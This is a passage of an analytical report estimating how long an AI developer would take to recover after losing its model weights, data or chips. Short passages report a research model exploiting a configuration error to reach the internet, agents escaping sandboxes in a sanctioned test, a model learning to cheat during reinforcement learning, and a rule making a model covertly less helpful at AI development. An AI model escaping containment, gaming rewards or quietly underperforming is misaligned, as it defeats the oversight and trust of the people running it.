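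Data for the next model is a bigger problem, because the project may have been relying on the lost model to generate it. Suppose the next model needs a trillion tokens of generated text and the lost model had produced only half. The project could start training on its other data and add the generated text later, but if the replacement for the lost model wasn't ready by then, the project would have to wait or use text from a weaker model. Losing a model that generates training data may therefore delay the next model even if it has little effect on time to parity.

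Some of the lost models may never have been used outside the project. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding and other work. Anthropic said it trains many such exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. If one of them had written training data, that data could survive, but no customer or partner would have a copy of the model.

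### A grader has to be running

In reinforcement learning, the grader has to score answers the new model has just written, so old scores for earlier answers are of little use. A grader that is a program, such as a set of software tests, survives with the code, but total loss destroys a grader that is itself a model.

Leading companies publish little about which graders they use in training, but they clearly trust models to judge work of this kind. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), one Claude model judges whether others succeeded in their programming sessions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) did what researchers asked.

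A replacement grader can sometimes be less capable than the model it grades. If the project has stored the correct answer to a physics problem, even a fairly weak model can tell whether a new solution reaches the same answer. Grading a research plan or the design of a large program is much harder, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A weak grader may then reward work that only looks good, and the new model may learn to produce more of it.

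In a published experiment, Anthropic tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured success on a scale where 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

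The 97% result suggests that a weak grader might set a project back very little, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. The method also came from a strong model. A project that had already lost its strong models could still use any methods they had written down, but it couldn't use those models to find better ones.

Safety filters have the same weakness as graders. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's protection against hacking misuse starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and a second trained model checks whatever the probe flags. A replacement with different weights would have different internal activity, so the project would have to retrain the probe. Retraining wouldn't reduce the replacement's abilities, but it could delay a public release.

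### Whether the project has to climb back generation by generation

Put together, these dependencies suggest an alarming argument:

1. The lost model learned partly from data and grades that the previous model produced.
2. The previous model depended on the one before it in the same way, and so on back to the first.
3. Total loss destroys all of these models.
4. So the project has to rebuild each generation in turn before it can rebuild the last.

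Step (4) doesn't follow if the data survives, so this argument doesn't show that losing the weights could delay the project by years. With the data, the project can train the latest model directly and needs only a replacement grader. Even if all the generated data is gone too, the project can begin with an open-weight model, which is much better than its own first models were.

The argument is stronger when a new model starts from its predecessor's weights, as Kimi K2.5 did from Kimi K2's. The project then has to repeat the earlier pretraining. It can still skip most of the work that went into the earlier generation, including post-training and testing, so it needs one longer training run rather than two full development cycles.

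To see how much a weaker starting point might cost, suppose a project loses its generated data and its model graders along with its weights. It keeps its problems, the automatic tests for some of them, and its chips. The lost model solved 80% of a set of hard problems, and the best available open-weight model solves 40%. The project proceeds in rounds:

1. The best model it has attempts the problems and grades the attempts that have no automatic test.
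2. The project trains a better version on the attempts that scored well.
3. The better version writes and grades the attempts in the next round.

If each round closes half of the remaining gap, the score rises from 40% to 60%, 70% and then 75%. If the project accepts any score within five points of the lost model's, it needs three rounds. With the lost model's data it might have needed only one, so the weaker substitute adds two rounds. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with each round taking three weeks. The top and bottom rows use the 97% and 23% from Anthropic's experiment, though the comparison is loose because that experiment measured a single stage of supervision on small models.

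| Share of the gap closed per round | Extra rounds, substitute solves 40% | Extra time | Extra rounds, substitute solves 60% | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | None | 0 | None |
| One half | 2 | 6 weeks | 1 | 3 weeks |
| One third | 5 | 15 weeks | 3 | 9 weeks |
| 23% | 7 | 21 weeks | 5 | 15 weeks |

These durations are all invented or borrowed, but the table shows that the quality of each round matters more than that of the substitute. Halving the initial gap saves at most six weeks, while raising the figure for each round from 23% to 50% saves 12 to 15 weeks.

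The rounds work only if something other than the substitute can separate good attempts from bad ones, because imitation alone wouldn't take the project much past the substitute's level. Software tests and stored answers can sort the attempts, so even a weak model that solves a problem once in 50 tries produces a correct solution to learn from. Without such checks, the project would need human judgment, or progress might stall.

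Much of the extra time could also overlap with pretraining. In the earlier example, pretraining takes 93 days, or about 13 weeks. During that time, the project could use a small share of its chips to run the early rounds on the open-weight model, and save the last round for its own new base model. Two extra rounds would then add nothing to the total, and seven would add about eight weeks instead of 21. This assumes the open-weight model can keep improving for that long, which gets less likely as it approaches the limits of its pretraining.

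A project that lost its weights probably wouldn't have to retrain each earlier generation of models in turn. It might need several rounds of post-training, mostly in areas where answers are hard to check.

### How much of the laboratory's work models do

The effect of losing models that work as programmers and researchers is harder to assess. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

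In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at this level the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

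That same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

There are several reasons to doubt these figures, which, taken at face value, imply that a total loss would remove most of a laboratory's workforce. All the figures come from companies reporting on themselves, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method of measurement and that AI systems helped to evaluate the work of AI systems. Anthropic says its eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation,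 offers a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very low value.

The OpenAI figure has similar limits. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

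The most useful figure for estimating a delay is how much AI speeds up the whole organisation. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgment. The following month, it said AI made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

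Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, also doubts that such surveys are well calibrated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Still, both figures could be roughly right. If a research project spends half its time waiting for chips, and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

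### What losing that labour would add

A recovery is partly staff work and partly waiting for chips. Only the staff work slows down without AI:

recovery time = chip time + staff work × speedup lost

Suppose the chip time is 93 days and the staff work would take 30 days with the lost model's help, for a total of 123 days. If AI had made staff twice as fast, they would need 60 days without it, for a total of 153. If AI had made them four times as fast, they would need 120 days, for a total of 213. If the staff's own estimate is right, losing the models as workers would add about three months, nearly as long as the training run.

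Staff may miss the models most when diagnosing faults. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. If ten such faults stopped a rerun one after another, fixing them would take 19 to 29 days longer without a model than with one. A project using a proven recipe on its old cluster should have fewer such faults.

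However, the project wouldn't have to work without AI. If an open-weight model made staff three times as fast, instead of the lost model's four, the staff work would take 40 days and the loss would add only ten days. The delay therefore depends much more on how good the substitute is than on how good the lost model was.

OpenAI came close to testing this in August 2026. After finding signs that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work on Astra to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. They evidently found other uses for the chips quickly, but OpenAI didn't measure how much useful research resulted. The researchers also still had OpenAI's other models, whereas after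 a total loss they would have only models from outside the company.

Outside models may also be worse substitutes than their test scores suggest. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, too close to tell apart. Anthropic gave each a $10,000 budget and 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a close relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its work. Three runs are very little evidence, but a project that had just switched models could easily run into unexpected failures like these.

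A rival might also restrict its model for this kind of work, a problem that an open-weight model avoids. A commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* page quotes Anthropic's original rule for Claude Fable 5, under which the company, without telling the user, made the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models, for example by building pretraining systems. According to a revision to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, such requests now go to an Opus model.

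The loss would also slow research on the next model. If a project that had been working at 1.6 times its unassisted speed spent four months without any AI, it would complete research that would have taken two and a half months with AI, putting it a month and a half behind. If it instead had a substitute AI that let it work at 1.4 times its unassisted speed for those four months, it would fall about two weeks behind.

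### Why the dependence may grow

These estimates could soon be too low. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude training other models by itself to improve their scores on public tests of behaviour such as deception. If models take over more of this work, losing them will remove more of the project's labour and possibly some of its knowledge.

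People may also get worse at the work they hand over to models. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Another said that on days when everything broke, they realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two accounts from one company, but they describe a real risk for a recovery, when staff would have to understand the system without the model that wrote it.

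People may also lose the habit of helping each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Earlier, Anthropic studied its own staff and found that some collaborated less with colleagues as they used Claude more. A project could restart office hours in a day, but people would need longer to relearn systems they no longer worked on.

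A team that lost its model weights would still have its code, but it might also be slow to repair code that none of its members had written or studied. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. As the codebase grows, staff will probably have read a smaller share of it closely.

People still hold most of the knowledge about what to do next. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. Anthropic tested research judgment by asking models for an alternative at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 improved on the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Another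 Claude model judged these comparisons, so the results call for some caution.

Projects could also come to depend more on earlier models without taking longer to recover from losing them, because open-weight models are improving too. If an open-weight model could do most of the lost model's work, the project could use it instead and avoid most of the delay. The danger is greatest for a secret project whose models are far better than any it could download, because its staff would be relying on help that no substitute could give.

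The best evidence would be a trial. A developer could give one research group only an open-weight model for a month, let another group keep the best internal model, and compare how long ordinary jobs took. It could also try to reproduce a small recent model using only stored data and an outside grader, which would test whether the rounds in the example are realistic. No developer appears to have published results from either test.

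Without such trials, the clearest warning sign would be a sustained rise in a company's overall pace of research when its staff had not grown much and its computing power had not grown much faster than before. METR thinks AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, so a project could become heavily dependent on its models while people still made the important decisions.

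## How falling compute costs change the time and price of retraining

The 93-day rerun in the earlier example uses the same computation and chips as the original run. Over time, a project can buy more and better chips, and it can learn to reach the same ability with less computation. Both trends make an old model much cheaper to replace, but they reduce the price very little for a model that finished training last month, which is probably the one the project would miss most.

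### More chips and better chips

The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year, so the clusters must have become roughly 3.6 times as fast each year. A project that lost a two-year-old model would therefore probably have a much faster cluster than the one it used to train that model.

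The price of computation falls more slowly. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, or by 10% if memory chips stay scarce. At 25% a year, the same computation costs about 2% less after a month and 44% less after two years.

New models still get more expensive because developers keep using more computation. In the scenario analysis, the cost of a leading training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, even if compute costs fall at the faster rate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a lower cost for 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

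### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. For example, halving the computation needed to reach a given level of ability is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Most researchers think algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold each year, but their central estimates range from 2.5-fold to 60-fold.

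The best-known figure is threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper on models released between 2012 and 2023. The method starts from a formula for a model's loss:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. The paper replaces N and D with effective values that grow exponentially over time, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they actually were. The growth rate that best fits past models gives the yearly gain. At a threefold gain per year, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. This covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning also used to train recent models.

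Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, and assumed that:

ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computation when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each with its own recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold. This result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

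The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it finds the least computation any model had needed by each date and fits a line to estimate how quickly that amount fell. The median rate of decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

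These figures are quite unstable, since those for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but a rerun without them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the high figures overstated the gain, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

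| Source | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, from the data | 16 or 60 | 2 to 30,000 for single levels |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The Epoch AI figure comes from its newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the other estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The newest figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pools four estimates. Tadepalli was mainly interested in how cheaply a finished model can run, so his figure is less direct evidence about training.

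### Which rate applies to a lost model

MIRI's figures measure how quickly it gets cheaper to reach an ability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because developers who are catching up know the goal is possible and can often distil from the model that reached it first.

A project that has lost its weights knows that the old model's performance is achievable, but it can't distil from that model. It might still benefit from something like the faster rates if other developers have models just as good, but if the lost model was well ahead of everyone else's, the slower rates are more realistic.

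Distillation can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher, which a project without a teacher would also need.

Some of the measured progress may not help a project that retrains a model at its original size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold, while the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the gains they could account for to the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to transformers, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes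 help more in larger runs. Transformers needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level that took more computation.

If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from applying known methods in larger runs. The lost model's recipe would already include those methods, so retraining the model at the same size would save less than the yearly rates suggest. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the conclusion requires extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times as large.

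*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models. It found that, among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fairly low test score fell 50-fold over about two years. At the frontier, however, computation accounted for 80–90% of the difference in performance. This suggests that a project could rebuild a mediocre model with much less computation than before, but would still need a very large training run to replace one of the best models.

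### An old model and a new one

The effect of better algorithms on a repeat is easy to calculate:

C(t) = C0 ÷ g^t

C0 is the number of FLOP the original run used, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the model's age in years. The table applies the formula to the 93-day run, assuming the project uses the same 200,000 chips.

| Yearly gain (g) | Model trained two years ago | Model trained last month |
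|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 15 days | 86 days |
| 3 | 10 days | 85 days |
| 6 | 3 days | 80 days |
| 16 | 9 hours | 74 days |
| 60 | 37 minutes | 66 days |

The shortest times for the older model aren't realistic. A large run needs hundreds of thousands of steps, so nobody could finish that run in 37 minutes. The project would instead use fewer chips for longer and keep the rest for other work.

The saving in money is more plausible. At $2 an hour for each chip, the original run costs about $890 million. If efficiency improves threefold a year, repeating the run two years later costs $99 million, or $56 million if chip time also gets 25% cheaper each year. These estimates may still be too optimistic. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to match a 2023 model that had cost tens of millions to train. That is roughly a tenfold fall in cost over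 three years, whereas threefold yearly efficiency gains would cut the cost 27-fold, even without cheaper chips.

The figures for the newer model are also too optimistic, because a leading developer already uses the latest methods, including some private ones that are ahead of the general trend. One more month of outside research probably won't improve its training recipe much.

The project may have found improvements of its own since the original run began, but it won't have tested them at full size. Suppose these improvements would cut the run from 93 days to 75 but raise the chance of failure from 5% to 30%, and that staff would notice a failure halfway through. Using the earlier formula for failed runs, the expected time falls only from 95 days to 91, and the project is much more likely to have to start over. Most projects in a hurry would probably use the recipe that already worked and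 accept a run of about 93 days.

Mertens and colleagues found that some models needed 41 times as much computation as others from the same developer to reach the same test scores, even after adjusting for release date. If the lost model was one of the less efficient ones, the project might already have a better training method on file.

### Costs that don't fall

Better algorithms shorten pretraining more than they shorten the rest of the recovery. If pretraining a two-year-old model now took only ten days, the 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning in the earlier example would still take about 42 days, for a total of about 52. Better chips also don't shorten the wait of up to six weeks before training starts.

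Retraining also takes chips away from the next model. It uses 200,000 chips for 93 days, or 18.6 million chip-days. If the next model needs 2.5 times as much computation, retraining uses 40% of the chip-days needed to train that model on the same chips. A project that owns its chips loses this time whatever the market price of renting them.

A project whose computing cluster is growing would recover some of the time lost to retraining. Suppose the cluster gets three times as fast each year and the next run would have taken 120 days. If retraining the lost model delays the start of that run by 93 days, the cluster will be 1.32 times as fast by then, and the run will take 91 days. The next model will arrive 64 days late instead of 93. This assumes that the new chips arrive on schedule and that the project can still pay for them after losing its product.

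A company could easily lose more in revenue than it spends on retraining. If it earned $20 billion a year from its models, it would lose about $7.4 billion in the 135 days needed for pretraining and reinforcement learning, more than eight times the $890 million cost of the chip time for pretraining. Some customers would switch to a rival permanently. The company could keep others by offering an open-weight model in the meantime, but it would have to charge less because the model would be weaker.

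A state project might have no revenue to lose, but the state would still have to go without the model for tasks such as defending its networks.

### Chips with nothing to serve

Some of the chips that had been serving customers can help with the retraining. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips, with 200,000 available for training and 185,000 serving customers. If it moves all the serving chips to the training run, it has 385,000 chips for training. When Meta doubled its chips, training went 1.86 times as fast. If speed increased with added chips as it did for Meta, the 93-day run would take about 52 days, or about 66 days if only half the serving chips were suitable.

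Many of a company's serving chips might not be suitable for training. The company may spread them across many sites, with connections too slow for a single large training run, or choose types that run models well but train them poorly. The larger cluster in this example also has more than 20 times as many chips as Meta's, so its chips might lose more of their speed to communication.

Reinforcement learning is a better use for these chips because much of the training time goes to generating attempts at tasks, which is nearly the same work as answering customers. During pretraining, the chips could also run the early rounds of post-training on an open-weight model.

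A company that offers customers an open-weight model during retraining needs some of its serving chips to run that model, so it has to choose between keeping its customers and finishing sooner. A secret project has fewer customers but probably also fewer serving chips. However, if its models had been doing research, the chips that ran them would also be available for retraining.

### Losing the chips instead

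The assumption that customers use 37% of a company's chips comes from a 2026 simulation of how long physical strikes on American and Chinese computing power would delay superintelligence. The simulation sets a target for effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts how many chips each country will have. It then removes some of a country's chips and measures how much later that country reaches the target. In the simulation, efficiency also improves more slowly after a strike, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

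The overall delay is roughly one to five years. No strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Destroying 50–90% of a country's chips a single time had little effect, because new chips soon outnumbered the lost ones. For example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and would have 300 a year later. If it loses 90 but still adds 200, it ends the year with 210, which it would otherwise have reached about four months earlier. After two years, it has 810 units instead of 900 and is only about a month behind.

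Cutting off the supply of new chips caused a much longer delay, nearly ten times as long at its peak. The delay was longest when the cutoff came years before the target, while most of the chips the country would need were still unbuilt. Repeatedly destroying new chips caused an even longer delay. But if the government gave 90% of the surviving chips to the leading project, much of the delay disappeared, and in the milder cases the project could end up with more chips than it would have had without the attack.

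The simulation has several limits:

- It depends on long-range forecasts of chip production, and the data on China is sparse.
- It assumes that the country keeps racing and paying for new data centres. Private investors might not, in which case the delays would be longer.
- It assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some gains depend on having enough chips for large runs, so losing chips would do more damage.
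- It covers only computing power, so it gives no estimate for lost weights, data or staff.

Losing only the weights should usually cause a shorter delay than the more serious of these strikes. The project still has all its chips and can start retraining as soon as it's ready. It can also continue running experiments and receiving new chips, so its algorithms and cluster keep improving while it recovers. If it had lost 90% of its chips as well, the 93-day run would take about two and a half years on the rest, unless replacements arrived.

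The comparison is less clear for a single strike on existing chips, since such a strike had so little effect in the simulation. Losing the weights could even be worse than such a strike if AI systems were doing most of the research. A project that lost half its chips but kept its weights could still run about half as many AI researchers, while one that lost only its weights would have none of its own until it had trained a replacement, perhaps four or five months later.

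## Adding up the delay: estimates for different losses

A large project that lost all its models but kept its chips, code, data and staff would probably need about six and a half months to have an equally good one again. With luck it might need only three and a half months, and if most things went slowly it could need almost a year. These totals are this report's own calculations from the times given so far, many of which are guesses.

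Recovery has five steps. The project secures its systems, restores its training pipeline (the software, data and cluster that a run needs), pretrains a new base model, post-trains it, and tests the result before relying on it. Security pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some evidence of how long a project might wait before it starts training.

### How long the 2026 pauses lasted

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly and then went through the jobs one by one. Reinforcement learning stopped for two weeks, but this was only part of the delay, and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August.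 According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large paused run restarted on 28 August, at least four weeks after the attack. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. A project that had lost all its models would need outside models or human testers to do this work, and it would probably take longer.

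The September pause began about three weeks after the large run restarted, so a project shouldn't assume that one security review will be enough. Some weaknesses may also remain after training resumes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

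Anthropic's pretraining delay was longer, although it wasn't a response to a breach. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as putting the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one.

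A thorough security overhaul can take even longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that began in early April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met the criteria for returning to their usual work by early summer, two or three months later. Training apparently continued during the overhaul, so this is better evidence of how long the work takes than of how long it delays a training run.

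For a project that has lost its weights, 11 days seems a reasonable minimum for securing the systems, with three weeks as a middle estimate and six weeks as a high one.

### Losing every model and nothing else

The table adds up the time each of the five steps would take a project with 200,000 H100s available for training. The estimates are for a case where saved answers, generated data and reinforcement-learning environments survive. Figures are in days unless marked otherwise.

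| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the systems | 11 | 21 | 42 |
| Restoring the pipeline | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Overlap between securing and restoring | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Pretraining | 66 | 93 | 150 |
| Post-training | 21 | 56 | 107 |
| Testing before use | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| **Total** | **105** | **194** | **347** |
| Total in months, to the nearest half | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

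To restore the pipeline, staff would reinstall the cluster's software from copies they trust, check the data for tampering and run short tests. They could do much of this while the security team investigated, which is why the two overlap. The times assume staff have an open-weight model to help them.

The middle figure for pretraining is the 93-day rerun. The low figure assumes that half the chips that were serving customers join the run. The high figure uses the trend in training times, which suggests about five months for a leading model in 2026. The assumed cluster is a plausible size. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for the training run behind Astra, its largest so far. If those chips are at least twice as fast as H100s, which seems likely for a new data centre, they match or exceed the computing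 power assumed here.

The middle estimate for post-training is 42 days of reinforcement learning, plus two weeks for fine-tuning and training new graders. In the low estimate, saved answers replace three-quarters of the reinforcement learning and the other work takes ten days. The high estimate is for a model that needs 93 days of reinforcement learning and gets no help from saved answers.

Stricter monitoring could add to the delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the models being monitored. Without spare chips, this could extend 42 days of reinforcement learning to about 50, but the idle serving chips could probably do the extra work.

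How long testing takes depends on what the project wants the model for. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released the model 27 days later. It spent part of that time building new safeguards, many of which a replacement model could reuse. Tech Trenches describes a new Anthropic rule for internal use that makes the company wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to build the next one. A project in a hurry might wait only a week.

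Some of the other work can overlap too. Staff can test early versions of the model during post-training and check the reinforcement-learning environments during pretraining. But pretraining has to wait for a secure, working cluster, and most of the reinforcement learning has to wait for the new base model. Pretraining and reinforcement learning take up 149 of the 194 days in the middle estimate, so doing everything else faster would help only a little.

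The low total assumes that every step goes well and the high total assumes that every step goes badly, so both are unlikely. If each step varies independently between its low and high figures, with the middle figure the most likely, the total would fall between about six and eight months four times out of five. That range is probably too narrow, because a shortage of chips, for example, would slow both pretraining and post-training.

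### Smaller and larger losses

The same method gives rough estimates for other losses. The figures are times to parity, except in the last row, which shows how late the unfinished run would be.

| What the project loses | Low | High | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its newest model | 1.5 months | 11 months | Whether the base model survives |
| All its models, but no code, data or staff | 3.5 months | 11.5 months | The length of pretraining and reinforcement learning |
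| All its models, generated data and environments | 4.5 months | 14 months | The quality of substitute graders |
| Everything except staff and chips | 8 months | 20 months | The time needed to rebuild the training system |
| A pretraining run at its halfway point | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | The length of the run |

A project that loses only its newest model but still has the base model it came from can skip pretraining and recover in as little as 39 days. If the newest model had a base model of its own and that is lost too, the older models can help staff with programming and grade answers, but this takes only 12 days off the high estimate. The older models would still be valuable for serving customers and doing research.

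Losing the generated data and environments adds about a month to the low estimate, because there are no saved answers to shorten the reinforcement learning. Staff can build new environments in two months, while the new base model is training. The high estimate includes a month to generate and check new data before pretraining, and eight more weeks of post-training because the substitute graders are weak. Building the environments takes six months in this case, but they are still finished before the base model is ready.

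Even environments that survive may need a lot of work. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments and spent roughly a month rebuilding the software around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A project that suspected tampering might have to do a similar review, although it could do so during pretraining.

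If only the staff and chips remain, the staff would need an estimated four to nine months before they could start a large run. The security work would easily fit within that time, so the estimate doesn't count it separately. The estimate also doesn't allow for a failed run, even though new code and the lack of old logs would make failure more likely.

A project that loses an unfinished run has to repeat the work it had done and wait until it is safe to restart. If the loss comes halfway through pretraining, the project has to repeat 33 days of work in the low estimate and 75 in the high one. A surviving checkpoint makes the delay much shorter. In February, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. It went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training.

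### Skipping to the next model

A project that has already planned a better model might not rebuild the lost one. Suppose it loses model A on day 0 and had planned to start pretraining model B on day 60. B needs 120 days of pretraining, 56 of post-training and 14 of testing, so without the loss it would have been ready on day 250.

Using the middle estimates, if the project repeats A first, it finishes A's pretraining on day 124 and has A back on day 194. B can start on day 124 if A's post-training runs on the chips that used to serve customers. If the project skips A, it can secure and restore its systems before day 60, so B could start on time. But research would go more slowly without A, so suppose B starts two weeks late.

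| | Repeat A, then train B | Skip to B |
|---|---|---|
| Model as good as A | Day 194 | Day 264 or somewhat earlier |
| B ready | Day 314 | Day 264 |
| Delay to B | 64 days | 14 days |

If the project skips A, it waits up to 70 days longer for a model as good as the one it lost, but it gets B 50 days sooner. In both cases, the delay to B is much shorter than the time it takes to match the lost model. A growing cluster would shorten the delay further.

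Skipping works only if B doesn't depend on A's base model or on training data that A had yet to generate. B's recipe is also less certain to work than A's. That risk existed before the loss, but a failed run would now leave the project without a strong model for longer.

If the loss comes after B's run has started, B's checkpoints are gone as well, and the delay is:

delay = time to secure and restore the systems + training time already spent on B

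If the loss happened on day 170, B would be 110 days into pretraining. Securing and restoring the systems takes 31 days in the middle estimate, so B would be 141 days late. The same kind of loss can therefore delay the next model by two weeks or by more than four months, depending on when it happens.

### What changes the estimate most

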